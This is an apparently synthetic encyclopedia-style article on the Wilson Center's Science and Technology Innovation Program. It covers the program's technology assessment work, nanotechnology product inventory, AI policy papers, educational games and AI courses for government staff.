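# The Wilson Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program and its work on AI

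## The program's origins and its work before AI

The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, or Wilson Center, is a think tank in Washington that Congress established in 1968 as the national memorial to President Wilson. It runs on both federal and private money. The Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) was its technology policy program, whose staff published reports, kept public databases and ran courses on new technologies for government employees. In April 2025 the Trump administration cut the center to the minimum required by law, and that October the courses resumed at the Meridian International Center, a diplomacy organisation also in Washington.

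In the 2000s and early 2010s, before the program took up AI, its staff worked mostly on nanotechnology, synthetic biology and ways of involving the public in decisions about science. Much of this work was rooted in an argument about how Congress should get technical advice after 1995, when it closed the office that had provided that advice.

### Technical advice after the OTA

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies and lay out policy choices before members had to decide. Such studies are called technology assessments. A committee chair requested one, a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the request, and the full report went to the committee, with a summary for every other member. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end, according to Transformer's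 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congress closed the office on 29 September 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

Members of Congress were still awash in information after they lost the OTA, Michael Rodemeyer wrote in the opening essay of *The Future of Technology Assessment* (2005), by Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon. He had spent fifteen years on the staff of the House science committee. The information came from lobbyists, advocacy groups, agencies and think tanks, many of which wanted something from members. Few members had scientific training, so they had little means of telling a sound study from one written to promote a policy. The OTA had understood the science, had no stake in the vote and known what a committee needed and when. The National Academies of Science could offer the expertise and the neutrality, but their reports often took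 several years and mostly answered questions that a sponsor had paid to ask.

Rodemeyer also suggested why so few members fought to get the office back. It had taken requests only from committee chairs, so other members hardly dealt with it, and many of those who had worked with it had since left Congress.

The closest replacement for the OTA developed within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. Congress had the GAO run a few pilot technology assessments from 2002, and in November 2008 asked it to make this work permanent. Richard Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) reported that in April 2010 the GAO was still considering only one or two studies a year, less than a tenth of the OTA's rate. In 2019 the GAO created a dedicated unit, the Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, which has since grown from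 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement.

### Two reports on a successor

David Rejeski's Foresight and Governance Project, the part of the Wilson Center from which STIP grew, produced the 2005 essays. The project dealt with long-term issues facing government, and Rejeski had worked on technology and environmental policy at the White House between 1994 and 2000. In the press release for the essays, *The Future of Technology Assessment*, the center's president, Lee Hamilton, said he hoped they would "rekindle the debate".

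Rodemeyer did not expect Congress to rebuild anything on the OTA's scale soon, and he was not sure that it should. An office funded by Congress will hesitate to raise subjects that embarrass the party in power. The OTA itself had largely given up long-range forecasting after members complained about it. An organisation outside government would have more freedom, but it would have to give Congress a reason to believe it. For this, Rodemeyer proposed strict procedures: peer review, balance and openness about method. He also wanted any such body to set out options and leave the choice to politicians, as the OTA had done.

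Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, doubted that the old kind of technology assessment could work anywhere. He argued that technology's large effects come from many inventions interacting, and that nobody can predict them decades ahead. By the time the effects are clear, the technologies are very hard to change. He thought the OTA had survived by quietly dropping prediction and writing good summaries of what experts already knew. Sarewitz wanted assessors to examine instead the people who fund and direct research, what choices they have, and whose interests and values those choices reflect.

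Sclove's report followed in April 2010, numbered first in a STIP series. Sclove had founded the Loka Institute, a non-profit that works to make research answer to democratic priorities, and he complained that the OTA had never learned to use the informed views of ordinary people. He granted that its reports were rigorous and good value, but thought they took too long, treated ethical and social effects unevenly, and gave a false impression that policy analysis can be free of value judgments. He argued that involving citizens would help with all of these problems. In his view, laypeople tend to be good at putting moral concerns into words, know things from daily life that experts leave out, and have a democratic right to a say. A participatory exercise typically takes two to twelve months, compared with about two years for an OTA report.

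His main model was the Danish consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, which served that country's parliament, picked a topic and either advertised for volunteers or wrote to about 2,000 people at random. From the 100 to 200 who replied, it chose around 15 who roughly matched the population and had no special knowledge of the subject. The panel spent two weekends reading and drafting questions, and the board then chose experts to answer them. At a four-day public forum in the parliament building, the panel heard and cross-examined the experts and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only plain errors of fact. The report was advisory but sometimes had an effect. After one panel deplored designing animals to fit factory farming but backed genetic engineering to treat incurable disease, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy.

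Sclove explained how these panels work more persuasively than he showed what they change. He treated the years after 1995 as a rough natural experiment, because assessment flourished in Europe and was absent in Washington, and he credited it with a role in Europe's caution over genetically modified food and its stricter approach to chemicals. But Europe and the United States also differ in their laws, parties, farming and public attitudes, any of which could account for the same outcomes. He also cited an OTA study that helped the government save more than $500 million, when a typical study cost about $1 million, but that is the office's own account of one of its successes.

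For the United States he proposed a network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), which would join universities, science museums and policy institutes outside government. He judged it more promising in the short term than a new congressional agency, whose staff would take few risks because they would remember what had happened to the last one. The network would be free to choose its own subjects, but unlike a congressional agency, it would not start with a client that had the power to act on its findings.

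ECAST was established, and its first large project was the American part of World Wide Views on Biodiversity, a citizen consultation in 25 countries (Worthington, Cavalier and colleagues, *Technology Assessment and Public Participation*, 2012). Over the following decade, its members settled on a standard method of framing the problem with the public, holding a citizen deliberation, and then using the results in an agency's decision.

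### The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies

By the time the 2005 essays appeared, Rejeski was already running an assessment from outside government. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies began that April as a two-year, $3 million project with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a national charity. Nanotechnology means making and manipulating things roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide. Substances such as carbon and gold can behave differently at that size, which is why nanotechnology attracted commercial interest and raised concerns about health and the environment. In announcing the grant, Pew Charitable Trusts (2005) said the project's purpose was to help business, government and the public deal with those risks early. Its advisers included a vice-president of DuPont, a research director at Hewlett Packard and the editor of *Science*.

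The staff did some of the work that the OTA might have done. They kept a database of research into the risks, argued that governments were spending too little on such research, and looked for gaps in federal oversight, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2012). They also began a series of focus groups and national surveys, eventually dozens, on public views of new technologies. Evan Michelson of New York University later wrote up the project as a case of technology assessment passing from government to private organisations, in a paper described in the Wilson Center's *New Case Study Examines STIP Nanotechnology Work*. Michelson had once been a research associate there, according to Loveridge's *Assessing the societal implications of emerging technologies* (2016), so his account is partly an insider's.

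The project's best-known product was the Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory, a public list of goods on sale that contained nanomaterials. Nobody in Washington had such a list before, and people in the federal government had come to accept a figure of about 80 products. Pew Charitable Trusts' *First-Ever Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory Accessible to Public* (2006) reports that the inventory had 212 when it went online on 10 March 2006. Of these, 125 were in the health and fitness category, which included face creams and hockey sticks.

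Staff at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies compiled the list by searching the web and used only online sources. They included a product if consumers could readily buy it, if the maker or somebody else described it as nano-based, and if that description seemed reasonable to them. They acknowledged that they had made no initial attempt to verify manufacturers' claims and had tested nothing themselves, and they warned that some products without any nanotechnology had "undoubtedly slipped through".

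Readers relied on the total despite the warning. In 2010 a team at North Carolina State University found more than 700 academic publications that cited the inventory, and decided to check it. For *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2010), Berube, Searson and colleagues followed up 391 entries that mentioned carbon, gold, silver or iron. They confirmed that 49% were available to buy and 20% were not, but could not tell for the rest. One maker of tennis rackets on the list insisted that its rackets contained no carbon nanoparticles. Some of the team's other results are less damning than they look. For example, most of the "iron" products had no iron nanotechnology in them, but the team had searched by keyword, and the hits included curling irons and flat irons. Berube and colleagues did not conclude that nanotechnology was rare, but they did conclude that scholars should be wary of using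 the inventory as evidence of how widespread it was.

In a 2011 chapter on the Wilson Center's website, Rejeski fitted a straight line to the inventory's yearly totals and projected 1,700 products by 2013. The relaunched inventory listed 1,628 in October 2013, close to his projection. But the totals depended on how hard the staff searched as well as on what companies were selling, so it is hard to know what the line was measuring.

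The relaunch was an attempt to address the critics' objections. In Physics Today's *Taking stock of the nanotechnology consumer products market* (2014), Todd Kuiken, a Wilson Center researcher, said that people had been "misusing the information" to make claims about safety and toxicity. Virginia Tech provided $25,000 for an overhaul, and its researchers worked with Kuiken and Rejeski to add fields for the material, its location in the product and the likely route of exposure. They also added a rating of the evidence behind each claim. Products backed only by the maker's word were categorized as "unsupported claim". The top category required supporting information from the maker and several independent scientific sources.

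*Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015) reported that the inventory, under the new scheme, held 1,814 products from 622 companies in 32 countries. For 49% of the products, the team could find no statement of what the nanomaterial was. Of the 1,259 products whose evidence the team rated, 71% came without enough information to support the claim that they contained nanomaterials, and nine reached the top category. The team reported these weaknesses even though it had good reason to want the inventory to look useful, since two of its members belonged to the Wilson Center.

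The total of 1,814 includes products that the curators had archived because the products had gone off the market or their makers had stopped mentioning nanotechnology. These made up 34% of entries, which leaves about 1,200. The paper's text gives 1,314 products for 2011, but its table gives 1,015. The higher figure fits better with the Wilson Center's 2013 press release, *Inventory Finds Increase in Consumer Products Containing Nanoscale Materials*, which announced a 24% rise since 2010.

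Despite its errors, the inventory could help regulators decide where to look, because they had few other sources. According to *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*, as of 2011 American manufacturers did not have to label nanomaterials, and carbon nanotubes were almost the only ones whose use they had to report. The inventory showed which kinds of goods were claimed to contain nanomaterials and how people would come into contact with them. Of the 770 products that Vance and colleagues examined for exposure, the main route was the skin for 58%, and users might inhale the material from 25%. Marina Quadros of Virginia Tech used the inventory to choose some of the children's products for a study of silver exposure, which she worked on with researchers from the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency.

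An agency could not use the list to determine whether a given product was dangerous, or even whether it contained what the maker advertised. For most entries, nobody knew the size or concentration of the particles, so nobody could assess the dose. The list also did not measure how much of each material was used. Silver was the material named most often, in 24% of products, yet world production of silver nanoparticles was about 2% that of titanium dioxide. Computer chips with nanoscale parts were probably in huge numbers of devices but hardly appeared on the list, because few makers advertised the nanoscale parts.

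To improve the inventory, the Wilson Center and Virginia Tech opened it to outside contributors in October 2013. Although 557 people requested accounts, only about ten people from outside the team ever suggested a change. France, by contrast, already required companies to report the nanomaterials in their products. Think tanks can't require this, which is the main limit on assessment from outside government. The inventory has also since lost its lead as a catalogue. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, a 2025 comparison of product databases, lists about 1,600 products for the inventory, compared with more than 5,000 for a Danish database and 10,860 for the largest.

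STIP applied parts of the approach to other technologies. Its focus groups and surveys covered synthetic biology (the design of new biological organisms), and in 2012 Rejeski wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* on what that field could learn from nanotechnology. The program's Synthetic Biology Project also compiled an inventory of products and applications. By 2013 STIP was also working on 3D printing and geoengineering, though a product inventory is much less suited to geoengineering, which isn't sold to consumers.

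### The Commons Lab

STIP's Commons Lab studied crowdsourcing and citizen science, in which volunteers collect or sort information that researchers and officials then use. Its staff were interested in how federal agencies could draw on such work, for instance in disaster response, and in the privacy and paperwork laws that made agencies wary of it.

The lab also helped catalogue the citizen science projects that federal agencies were already running. This catalogue was its most concrete output and its clearest influence on the government. The center worked on it with the General Services Administration, which manages the government's buildings and shared services, and it became part of CitizenScience.gov when that site opened in 2016. Congress gave agencies explicit authority to run such projects in January 2017, but the White House science office had been encouraging them to do so since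 2015, so it is hard to say how much the lab contributed. Rejeski took part in the same discussion, and the Wilson Center's *David Rejeski* profile lists an article of strategic recommendations for federal citizen science. The program remained interested in the subject after he left. NASA's *The Wilson Center*, a page on partners in the agency's Year of Open Science, describes plans by STIP's staff to study how open science could serve the missions of different federal programs.

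### From Rejeski to King and Wicker

Rejeski was directing the Foresight and Governance Project by April 2005 and STIP by 2010, and he still led STIP when the inventory relaunched in October 2013. He had run a futures unit at the Environmental Protection Agency before going to the White House. His interests shaped the program's early work, and the subjects he chose were mostly technologies with uncertain effects on health or the environment.

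Meg King, a later director, had managed international work for the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program and, until 2011, served as a senior aide on a House homeland security subcommittee, according to the Wilson Center's *Meg King* profile. She was director in 2021, when she testified about ethics and AI to a House committee. Under her, the program turned to ransomware, cryptocurrency, facial recognition and the security of space systems. She also founded the Tech Labs, six-week technology courses for government staff.

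Kellee Wicker succeeded King. She had been chief operating officer of NewDEAL, a non-profit that supports moderate state and local politicians. The Wilson Center release on her appointment describes STIP's task as analysing "how emerging technologies will impact international relations". Ten years earlier, the program's standard description of itself listed synthetic biology, nanotechnology and participatory technology assessment, and did not mention foreign affairs.

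## AI policy research and educational games

Most of STIP's work on AI explained the subject to policymakers or brought people together to discuss it. According to the Wilson Center's *The Science and Technology Innovation Program*, the staff aimed to "demystify" science and technology and offer a platform for dialogue. The Wilson Center website has a seven-page list of past AI work. Only three of the ten items on the first page are publications. The rest are blog posts, an article, an event, a video of King testifying to Congress and a link to another site.

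Little of this was original research. For the nanotechnology inventory, staff had collected data that nobody else had, but in their main AI papers they summarised published studies, made proposals or reported what people had said at a meeting. They usually wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and competition with China, and wrote little about the safety of advanced AI, meaning whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

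### The AI Lab research project

Eleonore Pauwels, who spent ten years at STIP, directed its AI Lab research project. "AI" stood for "Anticipatory Intelligence", according to her Foreign Policy Research Institute profile. STIP later taught government staff a separate introductory course, also called the AI Lab.

Pauwels studied AI alongside genome editing and compared the opportunities and dangers they raised in different countries. As the project's director, she wrote in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the project's mission was to develop "an ethos of responsible innovation for AI". In the Wilson Center interview *The Dual Nature of Artificial Intelligence*, she called AI a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. She wanted policymakers and the public to debate its effects on personal data, work and inequality. She was a research fellow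 at the United Nations University in 2018 and 2019, according to the Global Center's *Eleonore Pauwels*. Anne Bowser and Meg King wrote most of the AI pieces from 2020 and 2021 that STIP listed.

### A 2017 introduction to AI

Pauwels and Bowser wrote the program's introductory brief on AI with Michael Sloan, a research assistant, and Pietro Michelucci, who directed the Human Computation Institute. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bowser, Sloan and colleagues, 2017) began with what AI could do. Early researchers had hoped that a computer able to solve basic mathematical problems could show broad humanlike intelligence if it had enough information. Progress was slow, and funders lost patience in the 1980s. Interest revived when faster computers made the existing techniques useful for tasks such as medical imaging and business forecasting.

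The paper argued that the press was exaggerating what AI would soon do, and that the excitement did not seem to reflect "new fundamental advancements in the field". It said general intelligence depended on first understanding and measuring human intelligence, which nobody had managed. According to the paper, a program could pass the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing with it, by manipulating symbols without fully understanding what it was saying.

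The paper's main example was driverless cars. Road crashes killed about 35,000 Americans in 2015, and human error played a part in 70% of fatal single-vehicle crashes, so the possible benefit was large. But the paper said fully automated driving "could still take decades". It favored Nissan's approach, in which a car that can't handle a situation sends its data to a call center, where a worker interprets the scene and guides the car through.

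The brief centered on human computation, in which people do the steps in a computing process that AI does badly. In the stardust@home project, 30,000 volunteers searched a million digital images and found five particles of interstellar dust. In reCAPTCHA, people prove to a website that they are human by reading images, and their answers supply information that software had missed. Bowser and colleagues thought that such combinations could outperform both people and AI working alone, and might even be the route to superintelligence. Human computation extended STIP's earlier interest in citizen science and was also Michelucci's field. The brief recommended that agencies fund it.

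Several of these judgements are now out of date. Deep learning had already transformed image and speech recognition by 2017, and five months before the brief appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, although its staff still advise cars remotely when they get stuck, much as Nissan proposed. General-purpose models now write complex software and prove new theorems with little human help, and their developers did not have to explain human intelligence first. But the brief correctly predicted, when many people got this wrong, that AI would replace some routine but high-level mental work before it replaced low-skilled jobs that need dexterous hands.

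Their account of the risks has held up better. They explained that an algorithm could infer confidential facts by linking a person's birth date, job history and illnesses, and that a bank or insurer could then refuse service. The victim would struggle to prove discrimination if the algorithm was a trade secret. Incomplete data was another risk, because police photographs over-represent African Americans and a system trained on them may learn to associate black faces with crime. They compared a forecast that 47% of jobs were automatable with another that put the share under 10%. They also warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons.

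They gave the possible loss of control over superhuman AI one short paragraph, which contrasted warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a survey of scientists. They wrote that 52% of the scientists expected superintelligence to be good for humanity and 31% expected it to be bad, and took this as a sign that scientists thought the benefits of AI research outweighed the risks. But the survey was hardly reassuring. It had asked each expert to assign a probability to every outcome, and the experts gave a bad result a 31% chance on average.

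The brief later argued that keeping people inside AI systems would help humans stay in control as those systems became superhuman. It did not explain the hard part of the problem, which is how a person would check the work of a system too advanced for humans to understand.

The brief ended with five recommendations. Policymakers should commission detailed studies with companies and universities, such as studies of which jobs AI would affect and where. They should consider AI together with other new technologies and design for human participation. They should avoid centralizing regulation or expanding it dramatically, and let existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration did in medicine. They should issue guidance and support communities of officials and citizens, including ECAST, the network that Sclove had proposed. Funders should use prizes as well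 as grants.

The brief's advice on regulation had the weakest support. The brief stated that "experts agree" that expanding and centralizing regulation would inhibit growth, but the closest source it cited was a single Stanford panel. Its recommendations reached readers beyond Washington when the World Economic Forum reprinted them in *How to manage AI's risks and rewards*.

### An agenda for the 117th Congress

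On 3 December 2020, a month before the 117th Congress began, STIP held its first panel made up entirely of congressional staff. The panelists worked for both parties and both chambers, and some had taken the Tech Labs. In a summary for the Wilson Center, King presented their discussion as the start of an AI agenda for the new Congress.

When the panellists met, several AI measures were about to become law through the annual defence bill. They included a national research initiative, a White House coordination office and a task force on giving scientists and students access to computing power. Sam Mulopulos, an adviser to Senator Rob Portman, said every initiative of the Senate's AI caucus might pass by the end of the session, and that he was "all ears" for what to do next.

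The panel wanted more federal involvement in school science and technology teaching. Sean Duggan, an aide to Senator Martin Heinrich, described proposals to test military recruits for computing ability and to hire AI specialists directly. On trust, Dahlia Sokolov of the House science committee staff argued that laws can punish misuse after it happens, but that somebody must also prevent harm such as bias. To prevent it, developers would need agreed definitions and standards, and ways to measure whether a system met them. Sokolov wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which she called underfunded, to lead that work.

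The third set of proposals dealt with competition. The panel wanted closer cooperation between the Pentagon and technology companies, and Mulopulos reported that industry most wanted good public data from government. He also saw no reason the next administration would not want to renew the president's trade negotiating authority, which was due to expire in July 2021, and he thought the renewal bill would give Congress an occasion to debate competitiveness. The authority lapsed that month.

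King's summary is a useful record of what well-placed staff thought was achievable. It is less useful for judging whether they had chosen the right problems, because it contains almost no disagreement and no cost estimates for any proposal.

### Technology cooperation in North America

King and Jake Rosen, a program assistant at STIP, wrote *Building a North American Technology Trust* when the United States, Mexico and Canada had agreed on a new trade deal but not yet ratified it. King and Rosen argued that the three countries should work together because no single country had all the skills, data and government structures needed to develop AI and other new technologies well.

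Much of King and Rosen's reasoning was about China. Its large online population produced more data than any other country could match, except perhaps India, and its government could act quickly and with less concern for privacy. They doubted that computer-generated data could close the gap. They thought North America had complementary strengths in American universities and venture capital, Canadian AI researchers and health records, and Mexico's many engineers.

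They proposed a "Technology Trust" with four parts. Test centers, probably at one university in each country, would give researchers access to advanced computers and help policymakers with difficult questions. A shared store would hold anonymised data from governments and companies. A common legal framework would let the countries exchange ideas while protecting intellectual property, and an annual summit would review progress and funding.

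The case for complementary skills is stronger than the case for pooling data. The three countries have about 500 million people in total, compared with China's 1.4 billion, so pooling would narrow the gap without closing it. Later language models also learned largely from public internet text, for which a large home population is less of an advantage. King and Rosen recognised that companies would not want to give away valuable data, but their remedy, a government contribution to a clearinghouse, would not change the companies' incentives.

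### AI in the Global South

Under Kellee Wicker, STIP turned to poorer countries' access to AI. The Wilson Center's five-item collection *AI and the Global South* opens with the post *The Rise of AI in the Global South and the Need for Inclusion*, which gave Americans two reasons to care. The first was that people in different places notice different problems, so AI tools built abroad may prove useful in the United States. The second was that China was courting these countries while the United States had no systematic approach, which risked a repeat of Huawei's capture of much of the telecommunications market.

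The post's main example of success was Falcon, an open model that anyone can download, which researchers had used for work on chemistry and medical triage. But the government of Abu Dhabi paid for Falcon, and few other governments in the Global South could afford to fund a similar model.

*Developing AI Ecosystems in the Global South* (Wicker, 2024), the fullest paper in the series, drew on a private meeting in New York that September. Participants came from 12 countries in the Global South, two government agencies in richer countries, and three AI companies. Wicker's central claim was that local people should build AI for local problems, because big companies design for the widest market and lack knowledge that may exist only in a farmer's notebook or head.

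Every participant named brain drain as the chief obstacle. One said young people work for good grades specifically to win a scholarship abroad. Unreliable electricity, scarce computing power and a shortage of data in local languages made it harder to persuade them to stay. Universities, employers and governments also communicated poorly with one another, so students trained for jobs that did not exist and officials lacked technical advice.

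Wicker asked governments in the Global South to invest in AI talent and recruit some of it into public service. She wanted companies to hire locally and publish the datasets they collected. She wanted richer countries to build AI into their development projects and keep powerful open models available. She argued that restricting those models would not hurt China, because it already had better ones, but would lead developers in poorer countries to turn to suppliers who might not share democratic values. Chinese companies have since released the strongest open models, which makes her concern about suppliers more pressing. Wicker did not weigh the main argument for restriction, which is that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it.

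She presented the paper as the basis for further research. One meeting with unnamed participants could identify common complaints but not show how widespread they were in any country. STIP had already begun more focused work with the center's Latin America Program, including a working group of experts from five countries and an event in Bogotá, described in the Wilson Center's *AI Governance Colombia* (2024). Wicker has continued the argument at Meridian in *Betting on Billions of Builders*, which puts more emphasis on winning customers for American technology.

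### The Serious Games Initiative

STIP's Serious Games Initiative made games that teach players about public policy. In Marketplace's *At the Federal Games Guild, video games and public policy play together* (2023), its director, Elizabeth Newbury, said a game can't give people what a 25-page brief does, but she thought more people would play the game than read the brief.

The designers looked for policy problems that behave as systems, in which choices raise or lower measurable quantities. The Wilson Center's *Setting Sail on The Fiscal Ship* explains that the federal budget is a good fit because revenue and spending drive it, and a model can show the results of each combination of policies. The initiative first made *Budget Hero*, and then *The Fiscal Ship* with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank.

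A player of *The Fiscal Ship* first chooses up to three goals for government, such as fighting climate change, cutting taxes or protecting the elderly. The player then picks from more than 100 tax and spending policies. Each policy has a card that explains it and gives arguments for and against it. A line on the screen shows how the policy would affect federal debt over 25 years. To win, the player must earn three stars on every chosen goal and leave the debt no larger, relative to the economy, than it is today. A carbon tax raises money and helps with the climate goal, but it counts against the goal of cutting taxes.

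The game is meant to teach that stabilising the debt is possible but requires painful choices, and that many popular ways to save money save very little. *The Fiscal Ship as a Teaching Tool* (Lee, Schuele and Sheiner, 2019) explains that most of the figures come from the Congressional Budget Office and other official or expert estimates, and describes what the model omits. The model leaves out any effect of a policy on economic growth, so neither education spending nor a tax cut can pay for itself. It also leaves out most of the ways policies affect one another, although it blocks a few combinations that would badly distort the result.

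The game also builds in a value judgement by requiring every player to hold the debt at its current level, even though Lee and colleagues acknowledged that economists disagree about how much debt is too much. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, helped fund the game. The designers said that funders had no say over the content.

*The Fiscal Ship*, a game about budgets, had more than half a million players between its launch in April 2016 and June 2019. Those who stayed for more than a few seconds played for about 15 minutes on average, which is too short to read most of the cards. Lee and colleagues reported no test of what players knew before and after, so the evidence of learning is only anecdotal. At events where students played, some said they had changed their minds, including one who had favoured raising the Social Security age until he considered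 that poorer workers tend to die younger.

The initiative later applied the method to AI. *The Deepfake Files*, which drew on interviews with experts, covers ways to combat faked video and audio. *AI's Anatomy* deals with a 2019 study, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, of racial bias in an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Staff made the game for the public and also used it in the Tech Labs, according to the Wilson Center's *Serious Games Initiative* page. FableVision, the game's developer, says that up to six players try to correct a fictional version of the algorithm. Over three rounds, they vote on how much weight it should give to categories such as age, race, medications and annual health costs.

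Voting makes it easy to see that somebody has to decide what information an algorithm uses. But it simplifies the real case, in which the main fault was in what the algorithm was designed to predict. Its designers used future health costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated black patients as healthier than they were.

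## Six-week technology courses for government staff

The Tech Labs were free and open only to US government staff, whereas anyone could read STIP's reports or play its games. By early 2025 the Wilson Center described the labs as STIP's "marquee training offering".

### The Congressional Cybersecurity Lab

The courses began with cybersecurity. Jane Harman, a former California congresswoman who was then the Wilson Center's director, had the idea after a similar foreign policy course attracted interest from congressional staff. Meg King, later STIP's director, set up and ran the course. The first group started in January 2016, and later groups already had a waiting list, according to FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber*. King wanted to remove the subject's "scary factor", which she said arose because people might not understand how the technology worked.

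The Hewlett Foundation, a large private charity in California, paid for much of the early work through three grants totaling $750,000. The first was $400,000 over two years. The foundation's *For Support Of The New Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* (2015) explains that the aim was to teach the basics to policymakers who weren't experts and to build a lasting network of future specialists in Congress. The foundation added a three-month supplement of $45,000 in August 2017 and gave another $305,000 for two more years in February 2018.

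Participants learned how computer networks work and are defended, who attacks them and with what tools, and how government and companies can each respond to an attack. Every week also included a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab* describes small groups playing out scenarios that emphasized the role of Congress. This suited the audience, because a congressional aide may have to advise a member on whether to hold a hearing or change the law after an attack.

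Some of the teaching took place outside Washington, D.C. A congressional group that visited the University of Washington with King heard from the state's chief information security officer about the state's data security problems, according to the university's Jackson School.

### The AI courses

The Wilson Center started the AI Lab a few years after the cybersecurity course, probably in 2018. In June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) announced that the sixth AI Lab would move online, with sessions on Fridays from 12 June to 24 July. The 2018 estimate assumes that the center had been running two or three labs a year.

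The AI Lab stayed online well after the pandemic's first year. By fall 2022, the Wilson Center also offered a separate online version for the executive branch. Its invitation, *Executive Branch AI Lab*, advertised an introduction to machine learning, neural networks, bias, China's role and new research. The center said it taught congressional and agency staff separately because they had different learning needs, but the two AI Labs it planned for summer 2025 had the same six topics.

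In 2024 the center added an Advanced AI Lab for people who had already taken the introductory course. It first planned a course for congressional staff, starting on 28 June. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* shows that this became a joint course for congressional and executive branch staff, starting on 12 July. A second advanced course, for agency staff only, was due to begin on 6 September. Both courses were pilots, each with at least four of its six sessions in person.

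The Wilson Center's list of Tech Labs in spring 2024 covered only AI and cybersecurity, and the 2025 timetable had only AI courses. STIP dealt with other technologies in shorter events. For example, the Wilson Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) mentions sessions on quantum technology and semiconductors for former participants. STIP also briefed members of Congress themselves, including in a monthly "AI Primer" with the House AI Caucus.

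### Admission and attendance

The Tech Labs were meant for mid-level and senior staff, though the center also took "exceptional rising leaders". Applicants had to understand how the government makes law or policy, and the center wanted people who hoped for a career in national security policy. They didn't need to be working on technology already, which made the courses useful to offices where nobody handled the subject. But the focus on national security may have put off some people who worked on health or education, where AI also mattered.

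The Wilson Center planned to accept no more than 25 people for each course, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants could send a letter of recommendation from their member of Congress, chief of staff or another supervisor. For the cybersecurity course, the center strongly preferred people working in Congress, including agency employees on loan to congressional offices. Applicants who were not accepted could apply again.

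The Advanced AI Lab had stricter rules. Only former AI Lab participants could apply. The Wilson Center told applicants that it would probably not take several people from the same office and would give priority to those who could attend all six sessions. Meridian International Center, which runs the course now, also accepts applications from people with AI training from elsewhere.

AI Lab sessions ran from 2 to 4 p.m. on Fridays, so a full course had 12 hours of teaching. People who attended at least five sessions joined an alumni network, which offered private briefings, workshops, study trips and discussions with senior figures. Participants could also socialize after each session. The center hoped that people from different parties and offices would get to know one another and stay in touch, and it designed the course as much for this as for the lectures.

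### The 2025 syllabuses

The center's timetable gives only session titles, but these suggest what staff could have learned for their jobs. The introductory AI Lab planned for summer 2025 opened with "AI 101". Earlier descriptions of the course began with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An aide who understands this can check whether a bill's definition of AI covers the systems that worry its sponsor, and whether it also includes ordinary software.

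In the next session, participants would work through problems on computers and look at how organizations use machine learning. Somebody who has seen a model's results change with its training data knows to ask a company what data it used and how it tested the product.

The third session was "Computational Governance", and its title doesn't make clear what it covered. It may have been about control over computing power, which would have helped with bills that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of it, or about rules for automated systems, which would have helped an agency official decide when a person must review a computer's decision. Earlier versions of the course had a session on bias, transparency and fairness, which was still on the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* page in early 2025 but isn't in the summer list. STIP's staff had written about bias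 for years and used one of their games to teach it in the Tech Labs. Instructors may still have taught the subject under another heading.

"National Security, AI & Innovation" would prepare staff for issues such as export controls. Limits on selling advanced chips abroad may slow a rival's military, but they also reduce American companies' sales. "China and AI" would help staff judge the common argument that regulating AI would let China get ahead. To do that, an aide needs to know how good Chinese systems are and what rules Chinese companies face. The last session, "AI 102", covered new research and applications. It could help someone planning a hearing to tell a product already in use from a laboratory result.

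The Advanced AI Lab began on 21 March 2025 and was due to end on 2 May, so the April cuts came in the middle of it. Its first topic was the development of the most capable models. Some proposed laws apply only to these models, and staff have to know what distinguishes them from others before deciding which models a law should cover. The second topic was safety and security, which STIP's own papers had mostly not covered. Learning about it would help staff question developers about what they test before releasing a model and how they prevent theft.

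Staff could use the session on open source to weigh the benefits of wide access against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model. The session on AI and science would be most useful to people who oversee research agencies and decide what equipment and data to fund. The cybersecurity session combined the subjects of the two original courses, since AI can help attackers find weaknesses and defenders fix them.

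The last session of the course covered deepfakes. Possible responses include labels, detection software and criminal penalties, and a staff member would need to know which can work technically. The session's title was "Deepfakes, Disinformation, and Democracy" on an application form and "Deepfakes: Risks and Responses" in the spring 2025 timetable.

Twelve hours is enough to learn the vocabulary and some good questions to ask, but not to judge a technical dispute between experts. Even people who took both courses had at most 24 hours.

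### Attendance and evidence of learning

In early 2025 the Wilson Center said that more than 1,200 government staff had taken part since 2016. At 25 people a course, that would be about 48 full courses in a little over nine years, or roughly five a year. This is possible, but the center would have had to run courses often from the start. It had run only five AI Labs before summer 2020, which would be 125 places at 25 people each.

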